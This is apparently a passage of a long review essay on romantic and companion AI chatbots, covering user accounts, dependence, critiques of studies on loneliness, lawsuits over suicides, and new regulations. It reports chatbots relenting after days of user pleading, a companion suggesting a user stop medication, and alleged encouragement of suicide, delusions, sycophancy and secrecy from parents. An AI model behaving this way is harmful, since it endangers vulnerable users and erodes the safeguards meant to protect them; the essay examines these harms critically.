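Some people used a companion alongside medical treatment. An autistic man who saw his therapist twice a week talked to his companions on the app Kindroid when he had a meltdown between sessions, and could usually rejoin his family after about 20 minutes. A woman with depression and anxiety took her medication more reliably because her companion reminded her to. Another man stopped both his medication and his therapy after his companion suggested other ways to manage stress. He said his anxiety was much better, but Chen and Hiniker had only his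 own account of this, and people can feel well for some time before they relapse.

Neurodivergent users may have particular reasons to like a companion. Eight of the 13 people in *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* mentioned having autism or ADHD without being asked, and many considered it a key reason the relationship worked. A Reddit user with borderline personality disorder wrote that conversations with people were exhausting because every glance seemed like a judgement, and that talking to an AI partner left them with more energy for human friends. Research on scripted partners covers this subject much less.

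Users can also confide in a language-model companion, which they can't do with a scripted character. The Brazilian man had once told a girlfriend a secret. She told a friend, and the story spread through his whole social circle. He thought his secrets were safer with a large company, to which he was just one person in the countryside. That may be true of gossip, but the company could still leak his data or use what he confided to sell him things.

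Perhaps the oddest difference is that a chatbot can refuse a user and then change its answer. One woman told DeepSeek she loved it, and it kept replying that she should love someone in the real world. After she pleaded for three or four days, it agreed to be with her. A man on r/MyBoyfriendIsAI proposed to his AI partner, which replied that a human-AI relationship could never work. He kept courting it until it relented.

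These two users got a yes by persisting, much as players of dating simulations get one by reloading the game, but both users could regard it as the companion's own decision. The initial refusals may have been meant to protect users, but the woman who used DeepSeek mainly found them painful. Safeguards that give way after a few days of pleading could even strengthen a bond, because a partner who was hard to win may seem more real.

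### Do users become dependent?

Some of Chen and Hiniker's participants described their relationship as an addiction. One woman said it kept her coming back although she knew it was bad for her. Another had begun to doubt that her companion really liked her and stopped talking to him, but couldn't last more than a few days. She compared the experience to taking drugs. A third chatted from the moment she woke up until she fell asleep, skipped classes and stopped studying for exams. Seven of the 16 participants had broken up with a companion, and five of those seven had later gone back.

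Others stopped without much difficulty. One man wanted an AI girlfriend to relieve exam stress and lost interest when his exams were over. A woman who had turned to a chatbot after a human break-up deleted it about two months later, and by then she was enjoying life with her friends. Both relationships had lasted three months or less. Another man, who returned to his companions after about a year, said he would need them less if he had a more active social life. These accounts suggest that people find it easier to leave when the problem that brought them to the companion has gone away, which usually takes longer for loneliness than for exam stress.

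People with scripted partners have reported similar trouble. One forum writer in Karhulahti and Välisalo's study couldn't concentrate at school because of a cartoon character. Minnie reinstalled *Love and Deepspace* a week after her husband paid her to give it up. Dependence can develop without generated conversation, though generated conversation may make it more common.

The figures in *My Boyfriend is AI* seem to show how common harm is. Of the 1,506 posts, 71.0% mentioned no harm, 9.5% described emotional dependency or addiction, and 4.6% described dissociation from reality or confusion about it. A further 1.7% mentioned suicidal thoughts.

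These percentages are shares of posts, not of people. If 100 members write ten posts each, and 40 of them feel dependent but mention it only once, dependency will appear in 4% of posts although it affects 40% of members. One worried member who writes about little else could inflate the figure. About a fifth of the posts mainly shared pictures of couples, and someone posting an anniversary portrait has no reason to list the relationship's drawbacks. The 71.0% therefore can't show that most users are unharmed.

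The researchers could retrieve only the forum's top-ranked posts, from December 2024 to August 2025. Members of a forum that exists to support AI relationships probably vote for encouraging stories, and people whose relationships went badly may have left. Both possibilities weaken the paper's most favourable result, that 25.4% of posts described a clear net benefit and only 3.0% a clear net harm.

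Claude Sonnet 4, a language model, read the title and text of each post and answered 19 questions about it, including which harms the author reported. The researchers then had a second model, GPT-5-nano, repeat the task. When a post could receive several labels, about half of the labels chosen by either model were chosen by both. For example, if one model labeled a post with dependency and dissociation and the other with only dependency, they would match on one label out of two. Because the labels differed so often, a figure such as 4.6% is a rough estimate even for these posts.

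Agarwal and colleagues used a language model to find 8,207 exchanges between people and companions in their much larger collection of posts. They also used it to classify each companion's role, most often friend (36%) or romantic partner (31%), and to check for six signs of addiction adapted from a model by the psychologist Mark Griffiths. In Griffiths's model, an addictive activity dominates someone's life, changes their mood, has to be done more and more, causes distress when they stop, creates conflict and draws them back after they quit.

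By this method, 38% of exchanges with romantic partners showed a change of mood and 15% showed strong attachment. Disruption to daily life appeared in 25% of exchanges with AI coaches, 19% with guardians and 17% with friends. The figure for coaches may be higher simply because people discuss work and family more with them, and so have more chances to mention problems there.

Some of the signs of addiction are also very easy to meet. One user sent an AI boyfriend a picture of a burrito and ended up "blushing and squirming and completely distracted at work". Agarwal and colleagues count this as two signs, a changed mood and a companion that dominates the user's thoughts, but a new human boyfriend could have the same effect. They replaced another of Griffiths's signs, needing ever larger amounts, with attachment to the chatbot, but someone can be deeply attached without using it more and more.

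People checked 40 of the exchanges and found that the model's labels for addiction were 80% accurate. That error rate can greatly inflate the figure for a rare sign. If 5% of exchanges show a sign, and the model is right 80% of the time whether or not the sign is there, it will correctly find the sign in 4% of exchanges and wrongly find it in another 19%, for a reported share of 23%. The differences between roles are more believable than the percentages, provided the model makes mistakes equally often for each role.

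### Hoping to meet in another world

Four of the 16 young adults in Chen and Hiniker's study either wondered whether their companion could reach them outside the digital world or firmly believed it could. One regarded his companion as a god and imagined waking in her arms after he died. Another wondered whether death might take him to the world he had created with his companion. He was cycling home in tears one night when he thought he heard something and stopped to look for her. He later recognised that he had developed a fixation.

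Even in a random sample of 16, four cases would be compatible with a true share from about 10% to 50%. This sample wasn't random. The researchers contacted some participants because they had written publicly about their relationships. The four also include people who only wondered, and many people who aren't deluded hope to see someone they love after death.

Still, people with scripted partners rarely report anything like it. Even the forum writer who begged for a miracle to make Monika real knew that she was scripted. A language-model companion can encourage such a hope by responding as if it could come true. Another of the 16 asked her companion whether he would find her if he came into the real world. He said he would find her right away, and she concluded that he probably did love her. Monika could make that promise only if a writer had put it in the script, where every other player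 could read it too.

### Does a companion amplify what its user brings?

*The AI Amplifier Effect* proposes that a companion intensifies whatever psychological state its user brings, which would explain why similar companions help one person make friends and lead another to skip classes. The user writes the character, and the user's messages shape its replies, which affect how the user feels and what they write next. By this account, a companion helps users who are trying to heal and makes avoidance more comfortable for those who are avoiding people. One interviewee similarly said that language models "serve as a mirror".

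Pang and colleagues identify three things that influence the direction: a user's state at the start, whether they monitor the effect on their life, and whether they talk to other users. For example, one experienced woman on rednote contacted others who seemed too absorbed in their AI partners. Otome players support one another in similar ways.

Two cases show the range of reported effects. One woman had contemplated suicide after leaving a violent boyfriend. She gave her chatbot his personality, then gradually reshaped it into a "guiding partner", and came to feel confident and calmer when dealing with complaints at work. Another woman enjoyed bullying her AI partner and making him apologise. She said she had become more selfish, and that her human partner, friends and therapist had noticed her getting worse. The therapist had first suggested she use AI to relieve her feelings, but later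 advised her to rely on it less.

The first woman began in despair and got better, which looks like the opposite of amplification. The researchers can answer that the AI amplified her intention to heal, but if she had got worse, they could have said it amplified her despair. They know how participants started out only from interviews given months or years later, so they can always find an earlier state that matches the outcome.

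It also isn't always clear whether a change is good or bad. One interviewee was proud that she no longer needed to rely on men or friends, which the paper counts as empowerment. The paper also lists her among at least eight people who wanted to see friends and family less because they relied on AI. She had almost two years' experience with an AI partner, and it is still hard to tell whether the relationship had made her independent or isolated.

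To test the claim, researchers would have to measure people's states and intentions before they had a companion, then randomly give one to only some of them. For example, on a 0 to 100 scale of how connected people feel to their friends, those who want to practise opening up might start at 60, and those who want to avoid people at 40. If neither group changes without a companion, amplification predicts that companions will widen the gap, perhaps to 65 and 35. It would count against the claim if both groups fell by five points, to 55 and 35, because the companion would have pushed everyone in the same direction regardless of their initial state or intentions. It would also count against the claim if the groups ended at 60 and 48, because the companion would have helped the people who were worse off.

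Pang and colleagues go further and call the technology "agnostic", arguing that the same system healed some users and isolated others. But their interviewees used about a dozen services, each with different characters, so the product could explain some of the difference. Other experiments show that the product matters. The six apps that De Freitas and colleagues tested differed widely in how often they gave manipulative farewells. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, warmer versions of the model made people more inclined to seek AI companionship. Differences between users may still matter a great deal, but a company can make its companion more or less likely to encourage dependence in all its users.

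## Does using a language-model companion make people worse off?

A woman who makes friends after months with Replika can't know whether she would have made them anyway, so researchers have to compare companion users with similar people who don't have one. Some studies have tracked people who chose to use a chatbot, and found that heavier use was followed by slightly more loneliness or lower well-being a few months or a year later. Others have randomly assigned people to use a chatbot for a few weeks and have mostly found little lasting change in loneliness, but no one has yet measured the effect on people who love a companion for years.

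### Two years of Reddit posts

*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), by a team led by Aalto University in Finland, made the longest comparison. The team identified 3,451 users by searching 47,923 posts on Reddit's main Replika forum for phrases such as "my Replika". They then collected what these users had written anywhere on Reddit in the year before and the year after their first post or comment on a Replika forum.

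Software estimated what share of each person's posts expressed loneliness, depression, anxiety, stress or suicidal thoughts. It recognises words and phrases typical of forums devoted to these problems, and it classified about 90% of test posts correctly.

The researchers also collected posts from three comparison groups: people who discussed general chatbots such as ChatGPT, people who discussed voice assistants such as Alexa, and people who posted about films or cute animals but not about AI. These people may differ from Replika users in many ways, so the researchers used a technique called matching. A statistical model estimated how likely each person was to be a Replika user, based on how often they had posted, which words they had used and how much distress they had expressed. The researchers then compared Replika users only with people who had a similar estimated probability. For example,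 a woman who posted daily and often sounded depressed would be compared with others like her. This left 1,984 Replika users and between 5,657 and 6,770 people in each comparison group.

They combined matching with a before-and-after comparison known as difference-in-differences. Suppose the share of Replika users' posts that express loneliness rises from 1.0% to 1.8%, while the share in a comparison group rises from 1.2% to 1.4%. The increases are 0.8 and 0.2 percentage points, so the estimated effect of Replika is the difference, 0.6 points. The subtraction removes the influence of events that affected both groups equally, such as a recession, and of any lasting difference between the groups, such as one always having been lonelier.

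In the real data, the share of posts expressing loneliness rose by 0.4 to 0.6 percentage points more among Replika users than in the three comparison groups. The share expressing suicidal thoughts rose by 0.6 to 1.4 points more, and the share expressing depression by 1.3 to 1.8 points more. Signs of stress also increased more among Replika users than in any comparison group, and signs of anxiety increased more than in two of the three. Replika users also began to write more about relationships with other people.

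The paper also reports that Replika users expressed loneliness 63% to 106% more than matched users in the other groups. The absolute difference is small because few posts express loneliness at all. An increase of half a percentage point is one extra post in every 200.

Yuan and colleagues also interviewed 18 people in the United States who used companion apps. Many valued a companion that was always available and never judged them. One man, whose girlfriend had died, chose a celebrity character on Character.AI who reminded him of her. Others practised difficult conversations, for example with a supervisor, according to Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*. Talayeh Aledavood, one of the researchers, thinks that a companion's constant support makes human relationships seem more demanding, and that "over time, people stop reaching out."

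### What else could have made the posts sadder?

Bereavement could lead someone both to download Replika and to write sadder posts. Suppose a man's wife dies in March and he joins a Replika forum in April. His posts from the previous year look like anyone else's, so the researchers match him with people who haven't lost a wife. His posts then become much sadder and theirs don't, so the estimate of Replika's effect includes his grief. The researchers checked that the groups had been changing in similar ways beforehand, but that check wouldn't detect a sudden death. Their interviews suggest this is a serious problem, because participants often said they had turned to a companion during a period of loneliness, grief or relationship breakdown.

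The starting date is another problem. The researchers counted from a person's first post on a Replika forum, but someone might use the app happily for months and post only when something goes wrong. In February 2023, a month into the period they searched, Luka removed erotic role-play and distressed users filled the forums. Some of the increase in suicidal language could therefore be a reaction to losing all or part of a companion rather than to having one.

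The second year of posts also seems to include those on the Replika forums, where loneliness and relationships are ordinary topics. By definition, the first year includes no posts there. A user could therefore seem lonelier and more interested in relationships just because she had found a place to discuss them.

Replika may still be harmful despite these objections. The increases appeared relative to all three comparison groups, and a companion could both attract grieving people and make them feel worse. But the study can't separate these two effects, and Aalto University acknowledges that the findings don't settle whether relying on AI for emotional support is good or bad.

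### Following the same people for a year

Repeated surveys can show whether loneliness or chatbot use tends to come first. Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four English-speaking countries over 12 months for *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026). Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports that 2,149 people answered at least one of the four surveys, but only 979 answered them all. In each survey, between 26% and 30% of respondents had used a chatbot socially, which could range from asking for advice about a life decision to seeking companionship.

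People who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more four months later, and people who used chatbots more tended to feel more isolated four months later. So loneliness and chatbot use may reinforce each other. But when Folk and Dunn used a broader measure of social connection, they found that feeling less connected predicted more chatbot use, while chatbot use didn't predict feeling less connected.

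The surveys also asked about major events such as moving house or breaking up with a partner. These events didn't predict more chatbot use, which is some evidence against the idea that a crisis causes both the chatbot use and the loneliness. But the surveys measured isolation with a single question, and Folk and Dunn describe their analysis as exploratory.

In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied people who were more likely to have an established companion. They surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, about half of whom had used the app for more than a year, and reached 439 of them again about 12 months later. By then 108 had stopped using it. People who used the app intensively at the start tended to still do so a year later, and those who were using it intensively then had slightly lower well-being. A user whose initial use was one standard deviation above average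 would score only about 0.03 standard deviations lower on well-being through this continued use.

Heavier users also spent less time with people in person, which statistically explained much of the link. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as chatbot use displacing time with people. But they measured time with people only in the second survey, alongside well-being and current chatbot use. Someone whose friends had moved away might have less company, feel worse and open Character.AI more often, without the app having caused the loss of company.

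Sixty-three per cent of participants didn't return, mostly because they had left the website through which the researchers recruited them. Heavy users and people with higher well-being were less likely to return, so contented heavy users may be underrepresented. The researchers adjusted for this, but they can't know what the missing people would have answered. Among the 331 who returned and still used chatbots, 3.6% described a chatbot as a romantic or intimate partner. That is about 12 people, far too few to show how such relationships affect users.

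The average may also hide a more vulnerable group, the people with the most reason to look for a companion. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports that people with small social networks who sought emotional support from companions had lower well-being.

### Trials that assign people a chatbot

Random assignment deals with the bereavement problem because losing a wife doesn't affect which group someone is put in. In a large enough trial, each group will contain about the same share of grieving people.

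Experiments lasting minutes or days give the most encouraging results. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to a companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. They also found relief over a week of use. They attribute much of the relief to feeling heard, which they expected to matter more than the chatbot's conversational skill.

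A companion chatbot did less well in a two-week comparison with human strangers. *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (University of British Columbia, 2026) describes a trial by the university's Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues with 296 students in their first semester. Each day, some students texted Sam, a chatbot designed to be an ideal supportive friend, others texted a randomly chosen fellow student, and the rest wrote one sentence in a journal. Only those who texted a fellow student became less lonely, by around 9% according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Sam improved students' mood more than journaling did but had no more effect on loneliness.

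One explanation is that a stranger can become a friend in two weeks. Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners, but students were more likely to offer support in return when they were talking to a person. Li suspects that people feel less lonely partly because they can care for someone. The students also had plenty of potential friends nearby. Elizabeth Dunn, who also worked on the trial, thinks a companion might do more for isolated people, such as some of the elderly.

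*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with the companion app Replika or playing word games such as Wordle. Twelve people dropped out of the Replika group and 16 out of the other, leaving 155. Replika made no detectable difference to loneliness, social health or relationships with family and friends. After one and two weeks, its users wanted company and support more than the word-game players did, but this difference had disappeared by the end.

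With fewer than 80 people in each group, the trial could easily have missed an effect of a third of a standard deviation. The average could also be near zero because some people benefited and others were harmed, as we would expect if companions amplify their users' state. People who saw Replika as more human reported more positive effects on their relationships. But they scored no better on a separate 18-question measure of social health, so they may have overestimated how much Replika had helped.

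Larger trials can detect smaller effects, but some have no comparison group without a chatbot. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) worked with OpenAI and MIT to study 981 people who used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. The researchers assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. On average, people became very slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less. The researchers point out that the season could have caused both changes, because everyone in the trial had a chatbot.

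In the result most relevant to companions, people who spent longer with ChatGPT each day ended up lonelier, socialised less and became more dependent on it. But Fang and colleagues didn't assign how long people talked beyond the minimum. Someone having a bad month might have talked longer because of it, so this part of the randomised trial has the same weakness as a survey. The randomised comparisons showed much smaller or more mixed effects. For example, people assigned to personal topics ended up slightly lonelier but less dependent on the chatbot than those who chose their own topics.

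The four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues most precisely estimates the effect of a chatbot's warmth. Warm versions improved people's mood immediately after a conversation by 2.5 points more than cold ones, but this advantage shrank over the month. By the end, warmth had made no detectable difference to emotional health, a combined measure of depression, anxiety and general well-being. The true effect is unlikely to exceed 0.05 standard deviations in either direction, and an improvement of that size would move an average person only from the 50th to the 52nd percentile. The effect on loneliness and social contact was also close to zero. About 89% of participants completed the trial, so dropouts are less of a concern than in the year-long surveys.

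People assigned to discuss emotional topics finished with slightly worse emotional health than those assigned to discuss politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. A non-randomised comparison with people who had only one conversation suggests that the political discussions helped and the emotional ones had no effect. If that is right, the emotional conversations took up time that people could have spent on something more helpful.

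Warmth did make people more likely to show one warning sign of dependence, growing sadder about losing the AI while liking it less. About one more person in every 23 showed this pattern with a warm chatbot than with a cold one. The increase was one in 11 for people who had emotional conversations with a warm chatbot, compared with people who had political conversations with a cold one. A companion can apparently become harder to give up without making its user happier or less lonely.

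It may also make other people seem less satisfying. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) ran a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans. Some discussed personal problems every other day with a sycophantic chatbot, others with a neutral one or a challenging one, and a fourth group had no chatbot. People with the sycophantic version rated their satisfaction with real social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral version. They spent as much time with other people as before, but the chatbot seems to have changed how they felt about it. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three chatbots, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one.

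### Two weeks without AI

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), Zhao, Wang and colleagues randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either one day or two weeks. A browser extension blocked 36 services. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, which would move an average person from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. This group also met more people in person. Two weeks after the ban ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations.

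This is the best evidence that ordinary AI use can make people lonelier, though a difference as large as 0.10 would appear by chance about 3% of the time. Some participants said they had asked family or colleagues for help they would normally have got from a chatbot. The effect was larger among people with older ChatGPT accounts, but it didn't depend on how many minutes a day they used ChatGPT. If years of use gradually change whom people turn to, a three-week trial with new chatbot users wouldn't detect the change.

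The results call for caution because 86% of the two-week group completed the final survey, compared with 74% of the one-day group, although correcting for this gave similar results. Participants also knew they had given up AI, so some may have made an effort to see people. The ban had no clear effect on participants' mood or general well-being.

Above all, these people weren't giving up a partner. About 84% used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, and only 3% of the conversations they shared concerned relationships or personal reflection. Participants had to accept $40 a week to stop, which would probably have excluded a woman who thought of her chatbot as her husband. If she did stop, she might spend the two weeks grieving, as many users did when Soulmate closed. A short trial would then make the companion look beneficial, even if she would be happier without it a year later.

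### Why a companion can comfort someone and still make her lonelier

The short experiments and the year-long surveys don't necessarily contradict each other, because they measure different things. A 15-minute experiment can show how someone feels after a conversation, but not whether she will call her sister less often over the next year.

Suppose a woman's loneliness is 40 on a scale from 0 to 100. Each evening, talking to a companion lowers it by 5 points for a few hours. She also sees less of her friends, which raises her usual level by 0.2 points a week. After two weeks, she is at 40.4 before a conversation and 35.4 after it. She notices the relief, but hardly any trial could detect the 0.4-point increase. After a year, she is at 50.4 before a conversation and 45.4 after it. Each conversation still helps, but even right after one she is lonelier than she was before she had a companion.

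These numbers are invented, and the harm might level off or never begin. But they show why a user's own experience is poor evidence of long-term effects. She can feel the five points every evening, but she can easily blame the slow increase on work, age or her friends. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn similarly compares chatbots to crisps, which are worth eating if you're starving and have nothing else but shouldn't replace meals.

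The slow effect could also be good. The same article describes an experiment in which people thought of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Those who prepared for it with AI were more likely to have it than those who used AI for something irrelevant. If a companion regularly helped its user do this, her usual level of loneliness might fall over the year, and a two-week trial would miss that benefit as easily as it would miss a harm.

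### Six weeks is the longest trial

The longest randomised trial of a companion appears to have lasted six weeks. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, students who received a companion designed for wellness had better emotional and general well-being than students who didn't. The result is promising for wellness companions, but apps that sell romance have different aims. Six weeks is also only about a fiftieth of the time Masano had spent with Rinko.

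People can become attached to AI within weeks. In another study, *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent*, Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues followed 149 people for five weeks. They encouraged 89 of them to use a general chatbot for social and emotional conversations, while the other 60 used AI and the internet as usual. Attachment to AI rose by 33 percentage points in the first group. Attachment isn't itself a harm, and five weeks is too short to show what it leads to.

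Trial participants also differ from people with a chatbot partner in how much they use chatbots, their past experience with companion chatbots, and their control over the chatbot's character. Fang's participants talked to ChatGPT for an average of 5.3 minutes a day, and about seven in ten had never used a companion chatbot. When Yurina Noguchi's use was at its peak, she spent more than ten hours a day on ChatGPT, over 100 times as long. She had also shaped her chatbot partner, Klaus, herself, whereas trial participants use the chatbot the researchers give them.

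Trials could underestimate both the comfort and the harm a companion brings to people who seek one out, because participants who never wanted one may find it easy to ignore. Trials could also overestimate the harm, because participants may keep using a companion for the payment, while people who chose one can drop it when it stops helping. Nobody knows which of these differences matters most, and Dunn says it is still unknown whether chatbots help or harm people who are severely lonely.

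A trial could avoid this problem by recruiting only people who already want a companion. A company could give half the people on a waiting list free access immediately and the other half free access after six months. Researchers would need to check whether people still waiting had signed up with a competitor. They should count calls to friends as well as ask about loneliness, because contact with friends may start to decline long before users feel worse.

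## Which severe harms have appeared, and what safeguards followed?

A trial with a thousand participants can detect a modest change in average loneliness, but it will almost certainly miss a harm that affects one user in 100,000. Most of what we know about the worst harms comes instead from lawsuits, where the complaint and the company's answer each give one side's account. Courts have tested very little of these accounts because the best-known cases have either settled or are still going on.

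### Garcia v. Character Technologies

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI's developer, Character Technologies, along with its founders and Google, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died. According to Reuters' *Google, AI firm settle Florida mother's lawsuit over son's suicide* (2026), she alleged that he killed himself shortly after a chatbot imitating the *Game of Thrones* character Daenerys Targaryen encouraged him.

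Character Technologies argued that the constitutional right to free speech protected the chatbot's words. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway declined to accept that argument at an early stage of the case and let most of Garcia's claims proceed. Her ruling is not evidence that the allegations are true, because judges assume they are when deciding whether to dismiss a case.

The two sides agreed to settle in January 2026. The court dismissed the case and gave them 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the dispute, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). ABC 17 News reported that the defendants also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, but it could not immediately obtain the terms.

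As a result, no jury heard the evidence about Setzer's death, but some writers treat the central allegation as established. Psychiatric Times' *Uses and Abuses of Chatbot Companionship* (2026), for example, states that his chatbot "encouraged him to act on his suicidal impulses".

### Raine v. OpenAI and the cases that joined it

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died in 2025. His family's complaint alleges that ChatGPT had become his "confidant and therapist". According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, the complaint also alleges that OpenAI had technology that could identify and stop dangerous conversations, and used it to block requests for copyrighted material but not conversations about self-harm.

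OpenAI denied in November 2025 that ChatGPT had caused his death. In Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company says the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it his suicidal thoughts began several years before he used it.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. A chatbot can recommend help 100 times and still say something harmful in its next reply, and a teenager who was already suicidal can get worse. The chat history can't show what the teenager would have done without ChatGPT's replies.

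On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy combined the Raine case with eleven others against OpenAI, despite opposition from Adam's father, and paused all twelve until another judge could take over (San Francisco Superior Court, *Order Re Petition for Coordination*, 2026). Swift (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that there were about two dozen cases by July and that lawyers expected at least 50. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) put the number at 33 on 1 December. The litigation could last for years.

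Many of these cases concern adults. Lawyers filed seven of them together in November 2025, for six adults and one teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. The lawyers allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic, Fortune (2025) reported. In a memorandum to the San Francisco Superior Court, they also blame ChatGPT's memory, human-like empathy and constant availability, which are much the same things that users who campaigned to keep GPT-4o had valued.

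One of the combined cases involves Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker in Connecticut who, police said, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and himself in August 2025. Her estate alleges that ChatGPT intensified his "paranoid delusions" and helped direct them at her (Fortune, 2025). Soelberg's estate has brought a separate federal case over his suicide, and a judge refused to halt it in April 2026 (Daily Journal, 2026).

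A newer case shows how hard it will be to prove how a conversation affected someone. Charbel Habib, who lives in Lebanon, is suing over the death of his 15-year-old son, Mathias. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* (2026), he says ChatGPT led his son to believe that someone of his character was bound to suffer. The words "eudaimonia" (a Greek term for living well) and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. That count suggests what the sessions were about, but it can't show whether the idea came from ChatGPT or from Mathias.

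### The eight states' lawsuits

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that they mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about ChatGPT's safety. The states allege that ChatGPT has encouraged delusions, given dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. They also cite its sycophancy and imitation of emotion as evidence that OpenAI set out to make users dependent.

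Arizona makes the allegation closest to the concerns about companions. It alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling parents or friends (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*).

OpenAI responds that it has built strong protections for young people, including parental controls and a version for teenagers introduced in August 2026. It told Levy that teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average. This suggests that the typical teenager doesn't use it much, but the average could hide heavy use by a few. If 99% spent 12 minutes a day and 1% spent five hours, the average would still be just under 15 minutes.

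Eight U.S. states are suing OpenAI for penalties, damages and court orders requiring changes to ChatGPT, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). Florida filed a similar suit in June. All nine states' claims are at an early stage. They rely heavily on consumer protection law, so a court could find that OpenAI misled parents without deciding whether ChatGPT caused anyone's death.

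### Sexual conversations with minors

In August 2025, 44 attorneys general wrote to a dozen companies about AI assistants' sexual talk with children. According to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Demands Companies End Predatory AI Interactions with Kids* (2025), internal documents showed that Meta had authorised its assistants to "flirt and engage in romantic roleplay with children". Meta confirmed to Reuters that the document was authentic and said it had removed those passages.

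Meta's rules are better evidence than a complaint because the company wrote them itself. They show what Meta was prepared to allow, but not how often its chatbots did it or what happened to the children. Psychiatric Times also criticises Replika for a record of encouraging sexual dialogue with minors.

### Did scripted partners cause anything comparable?

The fieldwork, forum study and surveys of scripted partners record a student who couldn't concentrate, a marriage that nearly ended, heavy spending, and misery at loving someone who doesn't exist. None of them describes a death attributed to something a character said.

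The surveys and laboratory studies don't mention any deaths, but that is weak evidence that none occurred. If a scripted partner led to the death of one user in 100,000 each year, researchers following all of the roughly 3,000 participants for a year would have had only a 3% chance of seeing even one case. They questioned most participants only once, and users who had already died could not take part. Even if they had followed all 3,000 for a year and seen no deaths, the true annual risk could plausibly have been as high as one in 1,000.

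Lawsuits also can't show how dangerous chatbots are on average. OpenAI claimed more than 700 million weekly ChatGPT users in August 2025, and about nine in every 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. If ChatGPT's users die by suicide at the same rate, about 63,000 of them will do so in a year even if the chatbot has no effect on anyone. A 1% increase would add 630 deaths, which is many times the number of lawsuits but too few to notice in national statistics. Timing is poor evidence of cause in a single case. *The AI Amplifier Effect* mentions a Belgian man who killed himself in 2023 after six weeks of growing dependence on a chatbot, but his despair might have caused the dependence.

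Even so, language-model companions probably carry a risk that scripted partners don't. A scripted character can't learn that a player is suicidal or believes his mother is plotting against him, so it can't endorse either thought. For the same reason, it can't advise the player to see a doctor.

### What the new rules require

New York's law on AI companions took effect on 5 November 2025, and California's SB 243 on 1 January 2026. China's rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026, after the Cyberspace Administration of China published a draft for comment in December 2025. The table gives the draft's terms, which show what the regulator was aiming for but may differ from the final rules.

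| | New York | California | China (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| User mentions suicide | Refer them to a crisis service | Refer them, and have a protocol to prevent harmful content | A person takes over and contacts a guardian or emergency contact |
| Reminder that it isn't human | Once a day at most when a conversation begins, then every three hours | When a user could be misled; every three hours for known minors | Prominent notices, repeated if the user seems dependent |
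| Prompt to take a break | None | Every three hours for known minors | After two hours |
| Sexual content | No specific rule | Reasonable measures to prevent sexual images and direct encouragement of sex for known minors | Ban on obscene content |
| Manipulation | No specific rule | No specific rule | Ban on emotional manipulation and on obstructing a user who wants to leave |

New York's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. Californians who suffer an injury because a company breaks the law can sue it for at least $1,000 per violation.

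By the end of 2025, the United States had no equivalent federal law. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to explain how they assess companion chatbots' effects on children. A month later, senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors. In December President Trump signed an order against state AI laws, but in it he told his advisers not to propose overriding those on child safety. In March 2026 Psychiatric Times wrote that such orders could make regulation seem impossible, but that both parties' support for protecting children gave reason for hope.

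### Age limits

Character.AI went further than these American laws require. On 29 October 2025 it announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November and limit them to two hours a day until then. It then offered them Stories, in which users choose what happens next from AI-generated options. This format is closer to a dating simulation than to open-ended chat with a character.

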